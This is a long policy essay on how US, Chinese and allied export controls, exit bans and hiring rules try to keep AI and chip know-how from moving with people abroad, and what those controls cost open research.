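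State employment law can also make it harder to check employees for foreign influence. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for certain background reports. The employer must tell the employee in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent such checks, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it assesses.

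The article offers two ways around this. Under NSPM-11, federal agencies could keep the sensitive information to themselves and give a laboratory only a recommendation on whether someone should have access. Congress could also override California's procedures for a small number of sensitive AI jobs. Either would make mistakes harder to correct. If an agency confuses a researcher with someone of the same name, she may lose the most important part of her job without learning why. California requires disclosure largely to prevent such errors.

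As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have followed the order with any rule or published guidance specifically on foreign staff at AI laboratories. The 120 days that NSPM-11 allowed for partnerships ended in early October. BIS's November rule covers chips, data centres and chip designers, and none of the changes Holland & Knight lists concerns laboratory employees. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could set technical thresholds for worrying models and publish them in its temporary category for emerging technologies, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. BIS does not seem to have done so, and Kessler told Congress in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

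## How China and US allies control their own experts

The June order did not stop Anthropic's engineers from resigning and taking their knowledge abroad. China has begun to control such departures and has also written its own versions of both American rules. America's allies mostly regulate technology and let the people who understand it leave, although Taiwan and South Korea are partial exceptions.

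### China's technology catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A July 2025 revision added several methods of making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

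On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed 40 more entries, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for the other 26, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

One proposed entry covers the core technology of large AI models. A model could qualify if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or met a test of world-leading ability. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that the entry would cover source code, architecture design and methods of improving training, as well as weights. BIS's 2025 control used the same compute threshold but covered only the weights. Under the Chinese draft, a researcher in Beijing might need a licence to send her company's unpublished training recipe to California, whereas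 an American can usually send one to Beijing without a licence.

The draft is more lenient than Lutnick's order. The ministries proposed excluding model services and technology in the public domain, and granting automatic licences for some open-source releases and joint research with foreigners. They said most AI technology would remain free to export.

Comments closed on 15 November, and the entries were not yet binding. But since 16 October, exporters of the 40 technologies have had to register before selling one abroad, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreigner take control of its owner. An engineer's resignation does not require registration, though the commerce ministry can add other cases by notice.

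### The rare-earth rule

China dominates the processing of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and other products. In October 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry's Announcement No. 62 barred Chinese citizens and organisations from giving "any substantial assistance or support" to foreign rare-earth mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling without a licence (translation from ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*). This restriction closely resembles the US-person rule, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs compared it to BIS's rules.

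The Chinese rule has a more openly commercial purpose. BIS had to argue that work at an advanced chip plant could support weapons, while the Chinese ministry named the industry it wanted to protect. The Chinese rule also covers a narrower group, since it applies only to Chinese citizens. It would not cover an Australian metallurgist living in China, whereas the US-person rule would cover her if she worked in the United States.

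The announcement also contained a deemed-export rule. According to Pillsbury, "export" includes giving technology to a foreigner inside China, including through teaching, joint research, employment or consulting. ReConnect China, a University of Vienna project, lists exceptions for basic research and for technology already in the public domain. But publishing controlled technology without a licence breaks the rule. Under the EAR, by contrast, publishing unclassified information usually removes it from the regulations.

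A person can fall under both Chinese and US rules. Suppose a Chinese citizen with a green card works for a magnet company in Texas. Under China's rule, he would need Beijing's permission for his job. If he quit and went to Shanghai to repair Japanese machines for a Chinese company at an advanced chip plant, he would need Washington's permission.

The rule was in force for only about four weeks. China suspended it on 7 November 2025, together with five related announcements, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea (Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025)). The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the commerce ministry extended it on 9 November to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Voice of America's *China extends suspension period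 for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that the wider trade truce also expires on 10 January and that the two governments were still negotiating an extension in late November. No case under the rule seems to have become public.

### Manus and the limits on travel

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. A Chinese start-up founded it in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for $2 billion. Chinese regulators began a review in January, stopped two co-founders from leaving China in March, and in April ordered the companies to undo the completed deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Small (2026) reported in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*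 that regulators examined whether the deal had broken export-control and technology-transfer laws.

An acquisition can move an entire team that already knows how to work together, so officials who want to keep tacit knowledge in their country have good reason to review one. But China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus only after Meta had put some of Manus's technology into its products, and Meta's engineers could not unlearn anything they had learned from their new colleagues. In August Manus said it would operate independently again (CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)).

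China then wrote two broader regulations. The first, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it bars investors, including individuals, from transferring banned technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging training. Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) likens this to the American deemed-export rule. The Chinese regulation is closer to what the Bucy report recommended in 1976, because it covers experts who go abroad to teach rather than foreigners who come to learn.

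The second regulation, on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a citizen from leaving if they have violated export-control or technology-trade rules and "may thereby endanger" industrial or technological security, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. The regulation sets no maximum length for the ban.

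Song and Guan (2026), two Chinese lawyers, stress that officials may not ban someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. Officials must also give written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a Georgetown law professor, says in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials now define national security so broadly that people could easily lose these protections. China's immigration agency says the rules will not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

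*出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, says the regulation gives exit bans like the one in the Manus case a clear legal basis. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese firm that sells compliance software, says nobody had publicly reported a ban under the new provision by 6 November.

Reported practice already goes further than the regulation. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials had told some AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which relayed the report, officials chose people by their judged importance to the country and did not have to suspect them of a violation. In September Bloomberg added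 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unknown. Including families makes sense as a way to bring travellers back, since an engineer is less likely to stay in California if her children are in Hangzhou.

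### What the allies regulate

The allied laws differ on whether a person's passport, home, job or foreign ties should matter.

| Law or plan | Who is covered | What triggers it | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, travel rule | People in government-funded work on core technologies, and for three years afterwards | A trip to mainland China | Few public details |
| Taiwan, National Security Act | Anyone | Taking core trade secrets for China or another foreign beneficiary | Criminal charges |
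| South Korea | Anyone with access to core technology; specialists who sign an agreement | Leaking the technology abroad; joining a foreign rival | Prison sentences |
| Japan, 2022 guidance | Anyone sharing controlled technology | The recipient is a non-resident, or a resident under strong foreign influence | No prosecution widely known |
| Australia, 2024 offences | Anyone sharing listed technology in Australia | The recipient is a citizen of a country that is not exempt | No prosecution widely known |
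| European Union | Residents and companies | Help with a listed item for a weapons or certain military uses | No prominent case involving China |
| Netherlands, draft law | Anyone, including Dutch citizens | Seeking access to sensitive research | None, as a draft |

Taiwan restricts the departure of some people who hold technology, although Hamamoto concludes that only China does so. Taiwan's law on relations with the mainland requires some experts to get approval before they go there. The rule is much narrower than China's because it depends on government funding, so most engineers at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, can travel freely. If they take secrets with them, they face up to 12 years in prison under the National Security Act, which Taiwan amended in 2022. In August 2025 prosecutors used the act against three engineers accused of taking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre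 process. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker from Japan, a friendly country.

South Korea gives employers a larger role. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries, a company may designate key specialists and sign agreements with them that limit their moves to foreign rivals. A separate law on industrial technology punishes leaks. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory-chip technology to CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to the same company, and alleged that one had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand.

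Under guidance in force since May 2022, Japan tries to identify foreign influence directly. Previously, a foreigner who had lived in Japan for six months generally counted as a resident, and colleagues could share controlled technology with him without a licence. They now need one if he is under the strong influence of a foreign government or organisation. The commerce ministry's examples, in Hamamoto's summary, include professors with a second post at a foreign university and researchers who receive substantial personal funding from a foreign government's talent programme. Colleagues could therefore need a licence to share technology with a Japanese professor who has a job in Beijing, but not with his Chinese student. However, they may not know whether a foreign government pays a professor's living expenses.

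Australia adopted a rule much like the American deemed-export rule, as part of an effort to trade defence technology with the United States and Britain without individual licences. A Dutch plan would screen people before they enter a sensitive laboratory. It would cover Dutch and other EU citizens too, so it would not select people by nationality, but officials would have to screen thousands a year.

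### Could an ally have stopped the replacement?

Suppose an advanced chip plant in Shanghai loses the American who maintained its Japanese etching machines and offers the job to a Dutch engineer. Article 8 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation can require a licence for technical assistance, which includes repairs, training and advice given by telephone. The engineer would need one only if he knew, or the authorities had told him, that the equipment was meant for a weapons or listed military use. Europe has no counterpart to BIS's chip-plant notice. If he moves to Shanghai and stops being an EU resident, the EU rule will generally no longer cover him, whereas the US-person rule applies to American citizens wherever they live.

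The Dutch screening plan would not help either, because it covers people who want to enter laboratories in the Netherlands. A Dutch court did punish technical help in July 2025, when it sentenced a Russian former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia. But the court applied EU sanctions on Russia, and the EU has no comparable sanctions on China.

A Korean engineer would be more likely to be stopped, but that would depend on his employer. If Samsung had designated him as a specialist and he had signed an agreement, the company could ask a court to enforce it. In 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK Hynix engineer to stop working for Micron, an American memory maker, until his agreement expired. If the engineer bound for Shanghai had signed nothing, or had retired years ago, he could probably take the job as long as he used only his general skill. Prosecutors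 would have to show that he had passed on protected technology, the same difficulty American officials have under the deemed-export rule.

A temporary restriction may achieve little. For example, after the Taiwanese engineer Liang Mong-song left TSMC for Samsung, TSMC won a court order that kept him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, where he led the development of its advanced processes.

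None of these laws would reliably have stopped a Dutch or Korean replacement from working at an ordinary commercial plant, which fits the evidence that allied companies still had staff at SMIC in 2025. To close the gap, the Netherlands would have to restrict work at named plants or on advanced chips in general, and apply the restriction to Dutch citizens abroad. Dutch companies would then lose the service income that American companies had already given up.

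### Keeping experts in or keeping foreigners out

A travel ban lets Chinese officials stop an engineer from leaving the country without having to describe what she knows. It therefore avoids a hard question in American export control law, which is whether a piece of advice counts as technology, and is better suited to controlling tacit knowledge. But the engineer could still advise a foreign company by video call, so China also needs its rules on cross-border guidance.

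The limits can harm people who may have done nothing wrong. The Straits Times notes that they could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit, and could lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Engineers who miss a foreign conference also learn less from the other attendees. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, including one's own, subject to limits necessary for purposes such as national security. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

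Rules on what foreigners may learn leave citizens free to travel, but they cannot stop a foreign colleague who has already learned something, lawfully or not, from taking it home. A country that relies on foreign researchers therefore depends heavily on persuading them to stay.

In 1950 the United States tried to keep know-how in the country by stopping Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech who was suspected of Communist ties, from returning to China. It let him go in 1955, by which time officials expected some of his knowledge of American rockets to be out of date. He still knew how to train engineers and organise a research programme, and he went on to lead the development of China's missiles.

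## What the controls cost open research

The effects of today's export controls on research are hard to separate from those of other policies. This was also true in Qian's case, where the United States began to lose him when officials revoked his security clearance, a step unrelated to export rules. Since 2018, universities have had to deal with export licensing, tighter visas, stricter rules on declaring foreign ties in grant applications, and criminal prosecutions, often affecting the same people. Researchers have measured the combined effect fairly well, but there is less evidence on export rules alone, and much of it concerns paperwork.

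### Staff time, delay and refused work

Universities rarely apply for licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (2020), an audit for Congress, counted 680 applications from American universities to BIS between 2014 and 2018, less than 1% of all those BIS reviewed. The total includes physical shipments as well as deemed exports. BIS denied eight and returned about a quarter without a decision. Only 42 concerned electronics, while 253 were in the category covering special materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins.

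Most of the work is checking whether a project needs a licence. *2023 Screening Survey Results* (Nelson, 2023) covers 71 universities. Ninety per cent screened at least some H-1B visa holders, and 80% at least some international graduate students. Yet 30 of the universities had no more than one full-time post for export controls, and only 12 had three or more. One had no export-control office and left the job to its director of research integrity. Some of this screening is for people and organisations under sanctions, and would continue without the deemed-export rule.

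Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what that rule costs a typical university. COGR projected that the newer rules on disclosing foreign ties to grant agencies would cost smaller institutions an average of more than $100,000 in the first year.

Contracts are a larger problem than licences for many universities. A single clause limiting publication can cost a project the fundamental research exclusion, so that some foreign students may need a licence. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) reports two six-month surveys of such clauses at the same 20 universities. (AAU is the Association of American Universities.)

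| Clause in a federally funded award | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Defense Department clause requiring approval before release of information | 47 | 44 |
| Other limits on publication | 58 | 47 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Explicit export-control terms | Not counted separately | 26 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 4 | 37 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |
| Awards the universities rejected | 15 | 16 |

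The universities negotiated over nearly all these clauses. In the first survey, 75% of the cases whose length the associations reported took more than a month to resolve, and three took more than six months. Several projects in the second survey went ahead without some of the graduate students who might have worked on them. In another case, a university had worked for a year under terms it had accepted. The company that had subcontracted the work to it then announced that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, now required every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information.

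The two associations represent universities, and they didn't report how many awards had no such clauses. Their surveys are also old, but GAO heard similar complaints in 2020. Officials at four of the nine universities it visited said the Defense Department misunderstood fundamental research or applied the rules inconsistently, and the department admitted that some of its staff did. According to GAO, the department finished new guidance in August 2025 but had not sent it to the relevant officials by March 2026.

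The remedy in NSDD-189 is classification, which would exclude most campuses, because 70% of the universities in Nelson's survey do not accept classified work. A contracting officer who wants some control over a university project may therefore find a publication clause more practical, even though the policy was meant to prevent such clauses.

BIS must normally decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but it can pause the count in some circumstances. Some of the 31 companies in the CSIS survey complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports, but CSIS did not publish a separate average for deemed exports.

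Scientists also break the rules by accident. BIS described at least 12 cases in which universities reported their own exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, including vials of dengue virus, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Most arose because researchers had misunderstood the requirements. These cases involved shipments. Scientists probably find it even harder to notice when the deemed-export rule applies to a conversation, because nothing is shipped.

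### Departures and lost collaboration after 2018

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, mostly over matters such as failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later. The department ended the initiative under that name in early 2022.

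Xie and his colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to trace Chinese-origin scientists who moved from the United States back to China. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. In 2021 it reached five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. China had been spending heavily on research and offering good posts for years, so the initiative can explain at most part of the rise. Far fewer scientists left than stayed.

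The same team surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country and 72% did not feel safe as researchers. The team could not draw a random sample, and it warned that people with strong feelings about the initiative may have been more likely to answer. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also never do so.

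Among survey respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. When asked why they felt unsafe, respondents most often chose government investigations and anti-Asian violence. Export licensing was not on the list of possible reasons, so the survey cannot show whether it worried them too.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used CVs and publication records to compare how groups of researchers changed as relations between the United States and China worsened. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%, and their rate of leaving rose by 10%. This last figure is a relative change, so if 50 in every 1,000 would otherwise have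 left, 55 would leave after the increase.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy changes alone cannot explain these patterns, and point to perceived hostility. The deemed-export rule is an especially unlikely main cause, because BIS settled its nationality test in 2016 and changed it little afterwards. Still, a student deciding where to study may not distinguish a licence requirement from a visa refusal or a prosecution.

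The best evidence on scientific output comes from medicine. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. After 2018, the number of biomedical papers by the first group fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to the first group's papers fell by about 10%.

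The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic. By July 2021, the disclosed investigations had involved only 214 scientists, so scientists who had not been investigated probably accounted for much of the effect. In interviews, 12 scientists described losing NIH money, having fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and hesitating to start new projects with colleagues in China. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

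Jia and colleagues grouped scientists by their past co-authors, whereas the deemed-export rule depends on the nationality of the person receiving technology. Their affected group therefore included an American citizen with a co-author in Shanghai and left out a Chinese citizen in Boston without one. Most academic life science also falls under the exclusion for fundamental research. The result shows how a small number of investigations can discourage many other people, but it doesn't estimate the cost of licensing.

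Co-authorship figures are less precise. Drawing on data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, The Strategist reports that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, though the United States remained China's largest research partner. The pandemic began soon after, and the figures cannot separate its effects from those of policy. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) found that the initiative reduced the average quality of both the papers and the co-authors of Chinese researchers with American ties. American security officials might count that as a success, even though American scientists lost partners too.

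The evidence for computer science is weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found that about half of 1,078 American computer science professors of Chinese descent had started their careers after 2018. The paper presents this as a sign that tensions have damaged the group, particularly those in mid or late career. But a fast-growing field would have many recent hires anyway, and a list of current professors cannot show who left.

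A better test of the deemed-export rule would compare Chinese citizens on temporary visas with Chinese-born green-card holders in the same laboratories. Both groups experienced the prosecutions and the hostility, but only the visa holders are foreign persons under the rule. If their work suffered more in fields with many controlled technologies than in fields with few, licensing would be a plausible cause. Visa problems could also explain a difference between the groups, since green-card holders largely avoid them, but those problems should affect visa holders in both kinds of field.

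### Where leading AI researchers come from

The think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker is the usual source on where AI researchers come from. It recorded where researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their first degrees, and treated this group as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of those at American institutions, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States.

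*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives a higher foreign share, reporting that about 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degrees outside the United States. That figure appears to cover a smaller, worldwide elite, including people who work in Beijing or London, so it is not the foreign share of the American workforce.

Neither figure measures how many people the deemed-export rule covers. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in 2005 may now be an American citizen, and a Chinese citizen may have earned her first degree in Michigan. The 2022 data also predate much of the recent growth of AI companies. The figures do show that a rule which drove away foreign-educated researchers would affect most of the field's leading researchers. The next generation may be more exposed, since non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields,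 according to Kraus.

Immigration law already causes many of these researchers trouble. In a 2021 survey that Kraus cites, 69% of AI researchers in the United States said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good research. Those problems would remain even if BIS abolished the deemed-export rule.

### Employers who exclude too many people

An employer confused by the export rules may decide to hire only American citizens, which is often illegal. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many green-card holders because of their citizenship status. A company needs no licence to share controlled technology with any of them, so it cannot cite the export rules as a reason to reject them.

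The Justice Department has reached settlements with several employers that did so, mostly while trying to comply with ITAR:

- Clifford Chance, a law firm, agreed in 2018 to pay $132,000 after it limited a document-review project to US citizens.
- Honda Aircraft agreed in 2019 to pay about $44,600 over job advertisements that required citizenship or, in some cases, permanent residency.
- General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. It had combined its export check with its check on the right to work, and had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport.

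The sums are small for companies of this size, but the cases show that people can lose jobs because of export rules that don't apply to them. No one has counted the applicants who lost a job this way, and most would have had no way to find out why.

The department also sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and had wrongly cited export law as the reason. It dropped the case in 2025, before any ruling on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

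A Chinese engineer on a work visa generally cannot bring a claim for citizenship discrimination under this law, so a laboratory may decline to hire him to avoid applying for a licence. He might have a claim if the laboratory rejected him because of his national origin, for example by turning away everyone born in China. Not wanting to wait for a licence is usually a lawful reason to reject him, but it can be hard to tell whether that reason is a pretext.

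Universities often impose stricter limits on themselves. According to COGR and AAU, the University of California and many others forbid discrimination by citizenship in campus activities and treat a sponsor's ban on foreign researchers as a violation. A university with such a policy may have to turn down a grant that another would accept.

### When source code is speech

Export controls can also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The main cases concern encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, and the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls during the case.

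In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that made them ask permission before publishing was therefore a "prior restraint", which courts rarely allow. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that there was no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and that applicants could not challenge a denial in court.

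The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the judges could decide.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing source code but required a licence for most of the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules, and said that judges should also consider what the code does, because national security can sometimes justify restricting it.

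These cases make it hard for BIS to stop an AI researcher from publishing a paper or a training program, which the EAR mostly don't restrict. They offer less protection to someone who wants to explain a company's secrets to one colleague. That explanation is certainly speech, but the government could argue that it is restricting a private transfer of technology, not a contribution to public debate. A court would probably also give model weights less protection than source code, because people don't learn ideas by reading billions of numbers. No appeals court has settled either question.

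Most of the limits on judicial review that the judges criticised in Bernstein remain, and companies now report waiting far longer than 90 days for licences. If BIS required researchers to get a licence before publishing their training methods, it would face much the same objections as it did in 1999.

### When companies stop publishing

Researchers at AI companies once relied on the EAR's exemptions nearly as much as academics did. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it published a paper describing the model's size, structure and training data in some detail. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all of these, citing competition and safety, so the EAR cover these details for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.

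Suppose two laboratories discover the same way to make training more stable, and one plans to publish it while the other keeps it secret. Neither needs a licence today to teach it to a Chinese employee. If BIS added the method to the control list, only the laboratory keeping it secret would need one. Such a rule would therefore affect more of the field if the leading companies hid more of their work.

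Secrecy also makes it harder for universities to work at the frontier. A professor can publish freely about a model whose weights anyone can download, but to study the inner workings of a company's best model, she may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. If some of the company's information were export-controlled, her foreign students could need licences to see it. Even if they don't need licences, the agreement may prevent them from writing about what they learn.

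The exclusion could also narrow. Mayer Brown (2026) sees signs that the government may limit its traditional protection of fundamental research when a project or collaborator poses an elevated security risk. That would move the test from whether scientists plan to publish to who they are and what they study, much as the Corson panel proposed for its "gray areas".

### The case for accepting the cost

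Officials reply that critics overlook the harm openness can do. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost" on the United States. Such assessments are hard to test because the evidence behind them is usually secret. But the Roth case shows that foreign students can gain access to military data through a university project, even after the professor has been warned.

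Strider Technologies, an American firm that analyses public records for signs of foreign recruitment, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had returned to China since 1987. Some later worked on subjects such as missiles and hypersonic flight. Their careers show how a research post can help a foreign military programme without anyone stealing a document, but not how much each scientist learned at Los Alamos.

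Political arguments often rely on the number of foreigners who have access. In June 2026 two Republican senators complained of a "systemic exposure" at the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). They said Chinese nationals had made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal 2025 and held roughly 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs there. But much of the laboratories' work is open science, and the figures do not show how many of these people saw anything controlled.

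A university association told GAO that when university officials asked the FBI for recent cases of foreign students stealing sensitive technology, the FBI often cited cases more than ten years old. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, argued that four years of investigations had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. Security officials can fairly answer that prosecutions miss most of what worries them, because a student who lawfully learns a valuable skill and takes it home has committed no crime.

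They also argue that narrow licensing does little harm to research. The small number of university license applications and refusals supports this. The clauses in research contracts did more visible damage, and the Defense Department could remove many of them without changing export law.

The argument would be much weaker for a broad control on training frontier models. The current controls burden universities little because most of their work is exempt and they can choose other projects. An AI company that keeps its methods secret has no such exemption, and it could not easily move its foreign researchers to unrelated work while BIS considered their applications. If each application took 62 days, the 2025 average, a company with 300 affected employees would lose about 50 person-years of work on those models while waiting for the first round of licences.

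## Can restricting people hold back frontier AI know-how?

A company that kept 300 foreign researchers away from its models while it waited for licences would pay a high price at once. The case for making it do so rests on four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes tacit skill.
2. The skill travels mainly with people.
3. The people who have it are within American jurisdiction.
4. Rivals cannot soon develop it for themselves.

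A control on people works only if all four conditions hold. If China already has enough skilled engineers of its own, for example, it matters little how much of their skill is tacit.

### Lasers and bombs

The best-known study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), followed laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser from Quebec. No one succeeded using only written sources or advice from people who had not built the laser themselves. Even people who talked freely with a successful builder usually needed a long period of contact, and some still failed.

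In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what they were missing. The circuit diagram showed a wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long it should be. People who had visited a working laser used a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those with only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire had too much inductance (it resisted sudden changes in current) for the laser to work.

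Once someone realises that the length of the wire matters, they can explain it in a sentence. Some knowledge passes only through people because nobody has noticed that it needs writing down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case, in which Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Personal contact was important, but Collins also thought that slightly fuller experimental reports would help.

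In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a limited sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons. A later programme would have to reinvent part of the design rather than copy it. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

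An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified material. They produced a credible design but did not have to build it, so they avoided much of the work that had surprised the scientists at Los Alamos.

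The slow spread of nuclear weapons is also weak evidence that scarce skill holds countries back, because a bomb programme needs more than experts. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site. A country with excellent designers still can't build a bomb without the nuclear material, and AI developers may be similarly limited by access to chips.

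### What is hard to write down about training a model

AI developers have described problems much like the laser builders'. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model, reported that the model's error jumped on about 20 occasions during training. After each jump, the engineers restarted training from a version saved shortly before it and skipped a few hundred batches of data. They first suspected bad data, but the same batches caused no trouble at a different point in training. The jumps had not appeared in smaller versions, so a team without a large cluster would not have learned how to deal with them.

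Some mistakes don't even produce a visible failure. In a 2025 guide to training models, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described a run that had processed about a trillion tokens (pieces of text) before they realised the model was worse than it should have been. Parts of the model on different chips had started with the same random numbers. The repair was simple, but someone first had to suspect a problem in a run that looked healthy.

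Choosing the training data takes a different kind of judgement. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that about half of the training data was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was computer code and multilingual text. A rival can copy these percentages but still has to decide which web pages to discard and judge whether a mixture that worked in a small test will work in a model a hundred times larger.

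The hardest skill to pass on is probably deciding what to try. A company can afford only a few full-scale training runs, so its senior researchers must choose among many ideas on weak evidence. They can explain a choice afterwards, but a listener won't learn from the explanation which idea to back next time.

The premise that training takes tacit skill therefore looks sound. But the PaLM and Hugging Face engineers put some of that skill into writing and published it. Leading companies now publish less, and much of what outsiders lack may be secret rather than tacit. An employee can send a secret out of the company in one message, and the recipient can use it without an apprenticeship.

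### What can travel without people

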